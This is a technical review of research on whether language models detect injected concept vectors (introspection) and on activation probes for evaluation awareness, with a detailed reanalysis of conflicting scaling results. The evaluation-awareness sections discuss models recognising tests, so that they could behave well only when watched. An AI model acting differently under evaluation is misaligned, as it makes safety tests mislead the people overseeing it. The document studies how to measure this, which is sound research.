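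In the test, a message tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then announces Trial 1 and asks the question. The code adds the vector at the layer it came from, from the blank line before "Trial 1" to the end of the answer. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout the model, with 50 trials for each combination. In Opus 4.1, a layer about two-thirds of the way through worked best, and strengths 2 and 4 were roughly tied. With weak vectors, the model usually answered that it noticed nothing. With strong ones, it rambled about the concept or wrote garbled text.

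Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, report a thought and name the right concept. The tested model also had to report the thought before writing the concept word, because otherwise steering could make it write the word first, and it could then infer from its own text that it had been steered.

The 20 per cent rate comes from only ten successes in 50 trials, so the sampling error runs from roughly 11 to 33 per cent. Picking the best layer and strength also inflates the figure a little. However, the rate was similar, at 18 per cent, with a variant of the prompt that let the model talk about any concept it liked if it noticed nothing. With that prompt, the model didn't have to claim an injected thought to mention the word.

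### Three rebuilds and their recipes

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, followed the original method most closely, working mainly with Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey is a co-author, so this isn't an independent replication, but the team has published its code and full list of 500 concepts.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. It built on code that Neev Parikh released in November 2025.

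*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) changed Anthropic's experiment the most. It used repeng to make concept vectors for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and stopped steering before asking the model whether it detected an injected concept.

| Choice | Lindsey | Macar and colleagues | Lederman and Mahowald | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast prompt | "Tell me about {word}." | The same request | Follows the original | "Please talk about {word}.", with varied openings for the answer |
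| Baseline | Mean over 100 other words | Mean over 100 common nouns | Neutral prompts | "Please talk about anything." |
| Read position | Colon in "Assistant:" | Last token in the model's chat template | Follows the original | Last token, if repeng's usual rule applies |
| Direction | Activation minus baseline mean | The same | The same | PCA |
| Length of the vector | No rescaling mentioned | Original | Original | Probably 1 |
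| Layer | About two-thirds through | 37 of 62 | 20 to 90, one at a time | 21 to 42 of 64, all together |
| Strength | 1 to 8; 2 and 4 best | 4 in most tests | 3.5 to 6 (Qwen), 7 to 10 (Llama) | 20 |
| Injection positions | From the blank line before "Trial 1" to the end of the answer | Not given with the recipe | From the token before "Trial 1" to the end of the answer | The first exchange only, before the question |

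"Last token in the chat template" has the ambiguity described in the first section, which only the code can settle.

The repeng recipe also depends on its PCA method. The positive and neutral prompts for a concept are both fixed, so the library's default method could remove much of the difference between them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues mention "centered activation pairs", which suggests that they used the alternative, pca_center. They checked that the vectors worked for ordinary steering, and the "cat" vector, for example, made the model talk about cats.

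### Strength 4 can mean 18,700 or 4

The same strength of 4 appears in the work on Claude and on Gemma, which makes it look like a setting that another team could copy. However, the code adds a vector of length $\alpha\|v\|$, and Macar and colleagues report that their vectors had an average length of 4,664. Strength 4 therefore adds, on average, a vector of length

$$4 \times 4{,}664 = 18{,}656.$$

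If a second team scaled each vector to length 1, as several tools do, and kept the strength at 4, it would add a vector of length 4, which is too short by a factor of 4,664.

Such a small addition would almost certainly have no visible effect. A concept vector is the word's activation minus the baseline mean, so it can't be longer than their two lengths added together. For a concept vector of average length, at least one of the two must therefore be at least 2,332 long. Adding a vector of length 4 to an activation of that size changes it by less than 0.2 per cent. The second team would see no reports of injected thoughts and might conclude that the finding doesn't replicate, even though it used the right direction, layer and published strength.

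The original lengths also vary from concept to concept, with a standard deviation of 982. At strength 4, the injected vector has a length of 14,728 if the concept's vector is one standard deviation shorter than average, and 22,584 if it is one standard deviation longer. Macar and colleagues ruled out length as the explanation for why Gemma detected some concepts and not others, but a team that gives every vector the same length still runs a slightly different experiment.

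A length of 18,656 can't be copied to another model either, because activations differ in size. A more portable number is the ratio

$$r = \frac{\alpha\,\|v\|}{\|h\|},$$

where $\|h\|$ is the typical length of the activations at the injection layer. Suppose this was 30,000 in the first model and 100 in the second. Strength 4 would give a ratio of 0.62 in the first model, and the matching addition in the second would have length 62. Anyone who downloads Gemma can measure its activations and work out the real ratio. For Claude, outsiders have neither the length of the vectors nor that of the activations, so they can't convert its strengths at all.

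The repeng experiment also complicates the comparison by steering 22 layers at once. If each direction has length 1, a strength of 20 adds a vector of length 20 at each layer, for a combined length of at most 440. Whether that is a stronger or weaker intervention than the one on Gemma depends on the size of the activations in the two models.

Injection strength makes a large difference within a single model. Gemma reported an injected thought in 10.8 per cent of trials at strength 2 and in about 38 per cent at strength 4.

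### What the rebuilds found

The groups measured different things, so their headline percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Model | What the percentage measures | With a vector | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Trials in which the model reports a thought and names it | About 20 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | Trials in which the model reports a thought | 38.2 | 0 |
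| Qwen3-235B, layer 30 (Lederman and Mahowald) | Coherent answers that report a thought | 53.9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, layer 30 (Lederman and Mahowald) | Coherent answers that report a thought | 31.7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain prompt (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | Average probability of "yes" | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The same model, with a document about introspection | Average probability of "yes" | 39.9 | 0.8 |

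The average for Gemma doesn't show how widely results varied between concepts. In 100 trials per concept, the model reported a thought at least 90 per cent of the time for 55 concepts, including garlic and chocolate, and never for 63 others, including silk and mirrors. A team that tested only a few words could therefore get almost any result.

The zeros in the last column may also understate the false-positive rates. For Gemma, Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10. Certain higher numbers produced false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably led the model to claim it detected apples. Lederman and Mahowald had only 30 control trials for Qwen, so a true false-positive rate of nearly 10 per cent could have produced no false reports.

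Detecting an injected vector required chat training. Gemma's base model reported injected thoughts in 42 per cent of trials without a vector and about as often with one. The team also compared public checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of training. The model first distinguished the two kinds of trial after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Anyone repeating the experiment therefore needs to know the exact checkpoint as well as the model family.

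Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B often reported an injected thought but seldom identified it. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14 per cent of its coherent answers at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 75 per cent of the time. They conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects something unusual without access to what it is. On this account, the right word mostly comes from ordinary steering, which makes a model likely to write about the concept eventually.

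Two further experiments on Qwen support this. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. When the code stopped adding the vector at the end of the question, Qwen reported thoughts almost as often as before, but from layer 50 onwards it mentioned the concept much less.

### From 0.3 to 39.9 per cent with a changed prompt

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered a model while it processed a first message and a fixed reply, then removed the vector but kept the results the model had stored for those tokens. In a second message, they asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. They supplied the words "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". Any difference in that probability had to come from traces of the vector in the stored results, since the model was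 not being steered while it answered.

With a plain prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without a vector and 0.3 per cent with one. The team then added a document that explains how a transformer can use its earlier internal states and includes the abstract of the Claude paper. The probability rose to 0.8 per cent without a vector and 39.9 per cent with one.

These are average probabilities, so the 39.9 per cent figure doesn't determine how often the model would answer yes if it always chose the more probable word. If the probability were close to 40 per cent for every concept, the model would always answer no. It could answer yes in about two cases out of five if the probabilities were near 100 per cent for some concepts and near zero for others.

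The team also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on trials with and without a vector. With the document this is

$$\frac{39.9 + 99.2}{2} \approx 69.6$$

per cent, where 50 is chance. Meaningless filler of the same length had only a minor effect with this wording. With a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", however, the model reached 68 per cent without any document and 84 per cent with the filler, the best result of all 24 combinations. The content of a document therefore matters under one wording and hardly at all under another.

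The document does not help every model. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy fell from 75 per cent with the plain prompt to 38 per cent with the document, so someone who reused the successful prompt there would get a result worse than chance.

### Does steering just make the model say yes?

A vector could raise the probability of "yes" for any question, and then a report of an injected thought would not be evidence about the model's internal state. Lindsey tested this by steering the model during 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model didn't say yes more often.

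Victor Godet argued in a November 2025 post, *Introspection or Confusion?*, that steering biases the model towards "yes" in general. According to Macar and colleagues, he found that steering shifted Mistral-22B's logits towards "yes" by similar amounts for the question about injected thoughts and for control questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?".

The two findings are compatible, because a large change in logits can leave the sampled answers unchanged. The jump from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent in the repeng experiment multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. If the odds rose by the same factor on a factual question where "yes" started at 0.001 per cent, its probability would reach only about 0.08 per cent, and twenty sampled answers would almost certainly all still be "no".

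Questions for which the probability of "yes" starts near 50 per cent are a better test, because the same push would raise it to 99 per cent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included six such questions, for example whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and the probability moved by at most 8 percentage points. This is good evidence against a general push of that size, provided that each question, and not just their average, started near 50 per cent. On four questions that people and models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability moved by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions it moved more on these than on the question about injected thoughts, so steering may partly work by shifting answers that were already uncertain.

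The strictest control questions closely resemble the real one. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injected thought, and at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself. At those layers, the reports look like a bias specific to this kind of prompt. They therefore concentrated on layers 20 to 35, where the rates of yes answers to the two questions differed widely. Even in that range, at layer 30 and strength 6, the steered model said it felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of answers and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16 per cent.

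The model said yes more often to the original question than to any of these controls, so some of the effect remains, but the headline rate overstates it. The team interpreted the control about another model differently in an earlier version of the paper, which has also circulated under a second title, so citations of the result should specify the version.

### Noise, or any disturbance at all

The length of the injected vector alone can't explain the results, as it could if any large enough disturbance made the model report a thought. Random vectors affected Claude only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model reported a thought in just 9 of 100 trials. In Qwen2.5-Coder, random noise of the same length as the concept vector produced almost no change.

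It could still be that some concept vectors happen to point along one particular direction that leads to "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this with pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, steering first with $a - b$ and then with $b - a$. If a report requires a large enough projection onto a single direction $w$, only one of them can succeed, since

$$(b - a)\cdot w = -(a - b)\cdot w.$$

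In 23 per cent of these pairs, both triggered reports, so one direction explains only part of the effect. When the team took concepts that the model detected 66 per cent of the time and replaced their component along the most informative direction with that of an undetected concept, the detection rate fell to 39 per cent.

They then traced a mechanism in which some features of the later MLPs promote the answer "no" by default, and an injected vector activates many earlier features that together suppress those later features. Restoring the most important late features to their unsteered state reduced the rate of reports from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

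Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models respond to injection but dispute the interpretation. In the original design, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where the researcher adds a vector, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model is reporting the injection or just an unusual state. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and left the activations unedited. Four open-weight models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases.

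This conflicts less with the other studies than the titles suggest. Macar and colleagues also describe their mechanism as anomaly detection, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect only that something is odd. The remaining dispute is largely about whether that counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues apply the word in its strong sense only when a model represents something about its own representations, which correct answers alone cannot establish.

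### Asking where or which instead of whether

A localisation test avoids a bias towards "yes" more directly. The experimenter adds the vector in one of several places and asks the model which one, so a tendency to say yes doesn't help. With five places, each used equally often, guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time, even if the model favours one answer, such as the first place.

Godet moved to this approach in a second post, *Introspection via Localization*, in December 2025. According to Macar and colleagues, the model still did better than chance on a task that didn't require a yes-or-no answer. This answers Godet's earlier objection for that task, since a general push towards "yes" can't help the model locate the vector. It doesn't answer the objection from Singh and colleagues, because a model could find the right place by noticing which part of the text was unusual.

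Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model which concept they had injected. The model answered with a number from a list of nine concepts, which they shuffled between trials so that a tendency to write a word such as "death" wouldn't help. They measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the chosen one, which ranges from zero bits for unrelated guesses to $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits for perfect ones. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits. At that setting the model correctly identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

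The team read these choices from layer 62 of 64 using the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activation as if it were the final one, and the signal dropped in the last layers. The test therefore shows that information about the concept survived inside the model after steering stopped. Lederman and Mahowald object that information can survive without the model recognising it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. Their own results support it, since with the prompts that revealed most about the concept, the model could hardly tell whether an injection had happened.

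### Scoring, prompting or extraction

Much of the difference between the reported success rates comes from how answers were scored. Claude's 20 per cent includes only answers that name the concept, whereas Gemma's 38 per cent includes every report of a thought. Gemma named the right concept in about 47 per cent of its reports for the concepts it rarely detected and in 66 per cent for those it detected most often. Under Claude's scoring, Gemma's success rate would therefore be between 18 and 25 per cent, about the same as Claude's. The rates for Qwen3-235B (54 per cent) and Llama 405B (32 per cent) would both fall below 14 per cent.

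Lederman and Mahowald's percentages also depend on which answers and strengths they counted. They left out incoherent answers and accepted strengths at which as few as 5 per cent of answers at a layer were coherent. In the worst case, 41 of 821 answers would be coherent. If 13 of those reported a thought, the rate would be 32 per cent, although only 1.6 per cent of all trials had succeeded. They also kept only strengths at which detection peaked at 25 per cent or more, which raises the average for Llama. Qwen's rate in the ordinary condition peaks at 53.9 per cent in the paper's first experiment but doesn't go above 36.6 per cent at the layers compared in the second, possibly because the averages cover different strengths.

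The evidence that prompting matters is direct, because the change from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent happened with the same model, vectors, layers and strength. Prompting may also explain a disagreement over Qwen2.5-72B. Singh and colleagues didn't find the effect in this model, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got only 55 per cent accuracy from it with the plain prompt, but between 79 and 94 per cent when they added any of their documents.

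Prompts may have so much influence because chat models have learned to deny that they have thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests from Gemma's activations, reports of injected thoughts at strength 2 rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false reports from zero to 7.3 per cent. In two of the Qwen models and Llama 405B, the logit lens showed a strong lean towards "yes" in earlier layers, but it faded before the output. A small change in wording or training could therefore determine whether the signal affects the answer.

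Differences in extraction explain less of the known disagreement. The lowest figure in the table can't be due to bad vectors, since the same vectors gave 39.9 per cent with another prompt. The two teams that disagree most about whether models can name the concept, one working on Gemma and the other on Qwen3-235B, extracted their vectors in nearly the same way but steered at different depths. Correct answers in Qwen were most common at layer 70, and Gemma also got better at naming the concept when the vector was added at later layers, so a team that prefers early layers will tend to find that models detect the injection without identifying the concept. When Macar and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B, they used layer 75, whereas Lederman and Mahowald came to prefer layers 20 to 35.

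Lindsey asked Claude the same question with vectors made by two methods. Besides the word list, he used contrast pairs, such as a prompt in capital letters and a control prompt, but he showed only selected examples of these, and for other concepts. A measured comparison of two methods on the same concepts is still missing. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would be a good place to start, since its repeng vectors already work with a known prompt. A team could make a second set of vectors by subtracting the mean over 100 other words, add both sets at the same layers and with the same length, and ask the same question. It should also report the cosine between the two vectors for each concept, especially "cats" and "bread", which steered well enough but were never picked from the list by the model.

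## Two evaluation-awareness studies that found opposite trends

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, so researchers have looked for signs of this ability in models' activations. They make a concept vector from contrast prompts, as they would for steering, but use it to measure awareness. The better the vector separates test prompts from ordinary requests, the more aware they consider the model to be.

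Two groups used this method to test whether larger models are more aware of being evaluated, and their main results conflict. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that awareness rises with model size. Archit Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts with Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that it falls or changes irregularly with size within two model families.

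Noël reanalysed both studies in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (August 2026) and argues that the score depends more on the contrast prompts than on the model. Noël's experiments support this well, but they are weaker evidence that prompts caused the two studies to disagree, because both groups seem to have used the same contrast prompts.

### The method both groups inherited

Both groups adapted a method from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the paper's example pair, both prompts ask whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation, with "Yes" labelled A and "No" labelled B. One prompt ends with the answer A and the other with B. As in contrastive activation addition, the code records activations at the answer and takes the difference in means. It then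 scales this difference to length 1.

The team tested the vector on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Half of the prompts are labeled "testing" and half "deployment". The code scores each prompt by taking the dot product of the vector with the activation at every token and averaging the results. The vector comes from a letter in the assistant's answer, but the code applies it to all the words of a user's message, where it may not represent the same thing.

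The measure of success is AUROC, as in AxBench's detection task. Here it is the chance that a random test prompt scores higher than a random deployment prompt. Suppose three test prompts score 5, 3 and 2, and two deployment prompts score 4 and 1. The test prompt scores higher in four of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Nguyen's team got an AUROC of 0.816 from these contrast pairs at layer 23 of 80.

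The later studies use the distance from 0.5, the value for guessing, at the best layer:

$$S = \max_{l}\,\big|\text{AUROC}_l - 0.5\big|.$$

Because $S$ uses an absolute value, a vector pointing the wrong way also counts as a success. An AUROC of 0.3, which means deployment prompts usually score higher, gives an $S$ of 0.2, the same as an AUROC of 0.7. Taking the best layer also inflates the score, since a model with more layers has more chances to score high by luck.

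### Opposite trends from the same contrast prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues report results for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They mainly analyze the Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families. They describe the rise in $S$ as a clear power law, but they show only a smoothed trend line and give no exponent or margin of error. A power law also couldn't continue indefinitely, because $S$ can't exceed 0.5.

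They left Qwen2.5 out of the main analysis because its smaller models scored unusually high, and they cite reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. In their appendix, Qwen's scores don't rise with model size. The paper names only ten models from the other families, so the total of 15 may include some Qwen models.

Manek tested 11 models: six from Qwen2.5, three from Gemma 2 and two from Llama 3.2. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the best AUROC either fell as model size increased or went up and down. It came from late layers in the smaller models and early layers in the larger ones. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the SAD prompts and found none.

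The two studies therefore agree about Qwen2.5, the only family they both tested, since neither found a steady rise. Part of the conflict arises because their headline findings cover different model families. Their layer results also partly agree, because Chaudhary and colleagues found the highest AUROC at layer 2 in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and at layer 3 in the largest Gemma 3 model, which fits the shift that Manek reports.

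Both papers describe the contrast set as 203 unmodified pairs from Nguyen's project and use the same SAD prompts for scoring, but the text around those prompts may have differed. According to the blog post *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, Nguyen's team used a system message telling the model to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment, but only when making the vector. Chaudhary's team also used it when scoring the SAD prompts.

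The post's author tried all four combinations on the Gemma 3 models. Using the system message while making the vector lowered the AUROC of the 1-billion-parameter model but substantially raised it for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose best layer moved from the first to one near the end. One system message can therefore change how steeply AUROC seems to rise with model size, even with the same contrast pairs.

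Chaudhary's team saw a similar effect when they ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates. Hugging Face's default template gave a much higher score than the other two. The team took this as a reason to use each developer's own template, which is sensible, but the result also means that part of a model's score depends on its template.

### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Noël made new vectors from a different kind of contrast, between prompts that present a task as part of an evaluation and prompts that present it as real use. There are six evaluation framings, such as a trial monitored by an oversight team, and six real-use framings, such as a private chat or a request to a commercial service. Pairing each evaluation framing with each real-use framing gives 36 pairs. The task text is byte-identical within each pair, so only the framing can make the two sides differ. The code averages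 activations over the prompt's tokens, takes the difference in means and scores the result on the SAD prompts.

The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models. For each framing pair, Noël calculated the correlation between $S$ and the logarithm of the number of parameters. The table shows $S$ for three pairs that share the oversight-trial framing and differ only in how they describe real use.

| Real-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
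|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Busy commercial service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only one of these framings could report that awareness rises with size, falls with size or is unrelated to it. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

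These correlations make the differences between scores look larger than they are. In the private-chat row, the three larger models have almost the same score, so the correlation of −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model. With only four models, a correlation must be above 0.95 or below −0.95 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Only two of the 36 correlations are, which is about what chance would produce.

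Noël tested whether the slopes were noise by splitting the SAD prompts into random halves and computing every slope on each half. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for using only half the prompts. The slopes are therefore a stable result of the framing for these four models, though a fifth Qwen model might not follow the same trend.

Noël also found that each of the six evaluation framings correlated positively with some real-use framings and negatively with others. This is less informative than it sounds because, as Noël acknowledges, it would happen about 83 per cent of the time if each sign were decided by a coin toss.

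Noël later repeated the experiment on two other families:

| Family | Models | Range of correlations | Positive correlations | Variance due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% |

Both positive and negative correlations appeared in every model family, so the main finding doesn't depend on Qwen2.5. But most framing pairs gave a positive correlation in all three families, which mildly supports the idea that evaluation awareness rises with model size.

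### Stable vectors that disagree with each other

The vectors also changed with the framing. Across ten models in four families, when Noël made two vectors from the same framing pair but different tasks, their cosine was 0.9995. Vectors from different framing pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Reading only the last token gave similar cosines of 0.98 and 0.35.

About 27 per cent of the variance in the vectors was common to all framings, 40 per cent was specific to the evaluation framing, and 32 per cent was specific to the real-use framing. Most of the content of a vector labelled "evaluation awareness" therefore depends on how the researcher described the test and real use.

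The figure of 0.9995 is so high partly because every prompt on one side contains the same framing text, so adding tasks mostly repeats the same difference. The vector from a single task already had a cosine of 0.9925 with the vector from the full set. These figures are a poor guide to how precisely a vector captures a concept, since 100 tasks in one framing are closer to one example than to 100 independent ones.

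A vector from one pair in Manek's contrast set had a cosine of only 0.138 with the vector from the whole set, while vectors from two halves of the set had a cosine of 0.931 with each other. The 203 pairs contain many different questions, and averaging over them changes the vector substantially. The published method may therefore depend less on any one wording than Noël's vectors do, but it still depends on the question-and-letter format, which Noël's 36 framings don't use.

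### What it means that the model accounts for 0.8 per cent

Noël divided the SAD prompts into four blocks, which gives 576 scores across the four Qwen2.5 models and 36 framing pairs. A variance decomposition estimates how much of the variation among those scores comes from each part of the design.

Suppose there are two models and two framings. If model A scores 0.20 with both framings and model B scores 0.10 with both, all of the variance comes from the models. If A scores 0.20 with the first framing and 0.10 with the second, and B does the reverse, both models average 0.15 and so do both framings. All of the variance then comes from the interaction between model and framing, because which model scores higher depends on the framing.

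The Qwen2.5 results look more like the second case. Differences between models account for 0.8 per cent of the variance in scores, and Noël's figures imply that the interaction between model and framing accounts for about 46 times as much. The smallest model scored highest on 11 of the 36 framing pairs, and the largest on 14. The four models' average scores across all pairs differed by at most 0.023, while the published scores for the same models differed by up to 0.102.

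To find out how to make such comparisons more reliable, Noël used a formula from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests whose results depend on the choice of questions or examiners. With $k$ framing pairs and $n$ blocks of test prompts, the reliability of a comparison between models is

$$R = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + E}, \qquad E = \frac{V_{\text{framing}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}.$$

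Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models and $E$ is the error. The error combines the interaction between models and framings ($V_{\text{framing}}$), the interaction between models and test prompts ($V_{\text{prompt}}$), and the remainder ($V_{\text{rest}}$). A reliability of 1 would mean that the differences between models are the same however the researcher runs the test.

With one framing pair and one block, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because extra prompts don't reduce the interaction between models and framings. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that reaching the conventional target of 0.80 would take about nine framing pairs if models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. The OLMo-2 data give a similar estimate of ten.

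The 0.8 per cent figure depends on the models and framings tested. It would also be low if these four closely related models were nearly equal in awareness, and on OLMo-2 the share was 13.1 per cent. Noël deliberately chose varied framings, which increases the variance they cause. Framings written by many different researchers might vary less.

### Twelve ways to follow one description

Noël also measured how much the score depends on details that the published descriptions leave out. Twelve versions of the code, all consistent with the same description, gave different scores. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, more than any other single part of the design.

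The code averages over a prompt's tokens, but it may or may not drop the start-of-text token and tokens that contain only spaces. As with Dialz's scores, the first token can dominate the average. Suppose its dot product with the vector is 50 and that of every other token is 1. The average is 5.9 for a prompt of 10 tokens and about 1.5 for one of 100, so the score depends on the prompt's length. Without the first token, both averages are 1. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model doesn't add a start token but the smaller ones do, so a script that averages over every token includes a start token for all but the largest model.

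Windows files usually mark the end of a line with two characters and Linux files with one, and a tokeniser can turn these into different tokens. In Noël's own project, the prompts had the wrong line endings after being saved to a spreadsheet format and reloaded. This error alone reversed the sign of one of the main results until Noël found it.

*Truncation.* A script that cuts prompts to a maximum length removes the end of the long ones from the average.

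The search for the best layer can include or exclude the input embedding and the final layer. Noël at first recommended excluding them, but withdrew the recommendation after a test on new framings showed that the effect on reliability could have been anywhere from −0.283 to +0.244.

As with the framings, the 27.5 per cent figure depends on which versions Noël chose to write, and it doesn't measure how often research groups make each choice. Outright errors also occur. For example, a September 2026 study found code that read padding tokens by mistake.

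Noël matched the published scores for three of the four Qwen2.5 models to within 0.002, but only after finding the right token filter and line endings and turning off truncation. The score for the 7-billion-parameter model was still off by 0.019, even with the released vector.

### Two score files with swapped axes

Noël could check all this because the two groups had released much more than researchers usually do. Between them they published the vectors, the contrast prompts and scores for every layer, and Manek also published a notebook with the code.

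Two of the released score files have one row per test item, while the others have one row per layer. A script that expects one row per layer would treat the test items in those two files as layers. Their layer counts also don't match the models listed in them. These problems may be directly relevant to the disagreement between the studies.

Scoring the files as stored reproduces the published figure, while swapping the axes back reverses the published trend. Noël doesn't say which group's files these are or which order the group intended. If the stored order is a mistake, one of the two opposite trends may have come from a data-handling error rather than from differences between prompts.

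### Shuffled labels

A vector can separate the SAD prompts without containing anything about evaluation. To find out how well such a vector would do, Noël took Manek's contrast pairs and reversed a random selection of them before averaging:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = \pm 1.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two answers in pair $i$. The random signs shuffle which answer in each pair represents testing, while the prompts, the averaging and the search for the best layer stay the same. Noël repeated this 200 times for each model and compared the published score with the average score from the shuffled runs, called the floor.

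Manek's notebook contains two prompt formats, one using the system message and the other the user message, with no record of which produced the published scores. Noël therefore calculated the floor for both. Across the four Qwen2.5 models and both formats, the floor was 70 to 116 per cent of the published score.

The published score for the 0.5-billion-parameter model is 0.211. That is about two standard deviations above the floor of 0.148 in one format, but barely distinguishable from the floor of 0.206 in the other. One model scored at least two standard deviations above its floor with the system message, and two others did with the user's message, but none did with both.

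The 7-billion-parameter model's published score of 0.190 is below both floors, 0.220 and 0.203. This is also the score Noël couldn't reproduce. Noël's scoring of the released vector gave about 0.21, between the two floors, so this result is too uncertain to interpret.

The floors are high partly because $S$ ignores the vector's sign. A random vector is as likely to give an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6. These average to 0.5, but each is 0.1 away from it, and choosing the best layer increases that distance. The averaging may be why Nguyen and colleagues found random vectors close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.517.

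Shuffling doesn't always remove the concept either. Suppose five pairs all have the difference (2, 0) and the script reverses two of them. The average is then (0.4, 0), which is shorter but points in the same direction, so it gets the same score as the original vector. In general, a shuffled vector resembles the original about as closely as a single pair's difference does.

That resemblance is small for Manek's set (the cosine for one pair is 0.138), so the control is reasonably clean. With Noël's own framings, where the cosine for one task is 0.9925, a shuffled vector could be almost identical to the real one. Noël also reports that only three of 11 model-concept combinations cleared their floors in a test that covered both refusal and evaluation awareness. That result is harder to interpret because it includes vectors from Noël's framings.

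### Multiple-choice questions against real requests

The test prompts in SAD are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are requests from real users, so the two sets differ in more than their purpose. Noël trained a simple classifier that used only which words each prompt contained, and it separated held-out test and deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated testing, while "write" and "message" indicated deployment.

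Nguyen's team had tested only two superficial explanations, prompt length and the number of special characters, which gave AUROCs of 0.584 and 0.598, and concluded that their vector captured something meaningful. The word classifier is a much stronger alternative, and Noël's result means that this test can't distinguish awareness of an evaluation from recognition of a multiple-choice question. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier learned from SAD's own labels and the concept vector did not, so the result doesn't prove that the vectors detect only the format.

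The same problem affects another result in *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*. In Gemma 4 31B, a trained classifier used the activations to label 173 of the 200 test prompts as evaluation-like, but the model mentioned being tested in its response to only 11 of them. The post presents this as awareness that the model doesn't voice, but a classifier that had learned to recognise the format of the questions would produce the same gap.

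### How much of each trend survives

Noël could correct Chaudhary and colleagues' results only for choosing the best of many layers. That choice accounted for about 30 per cent of a typical score, but the inflation hardly grew with model size, so the correlation between score and size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. The trend survives, though with 15 models the margin of error runs from about 0.07 to 0.83, and even that range assumes that models from the same family are independent. Noël did not run the shuffled-label control, which would have required running all 15 models again, including the one with 70 billion parameters.

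Manek's claim that the best layer moves earlier in larger models has weaker support. Several layers often have almost the same AUROC, so a small change in the test prompts can move the best layer a long way. When Noël resampled the prompts, the best layer varied across 26 per cent of the depth of a typical model, and 83 per cent in the most extreme case. The shift may be real, but a single best layer per model is too unstable to establish it.

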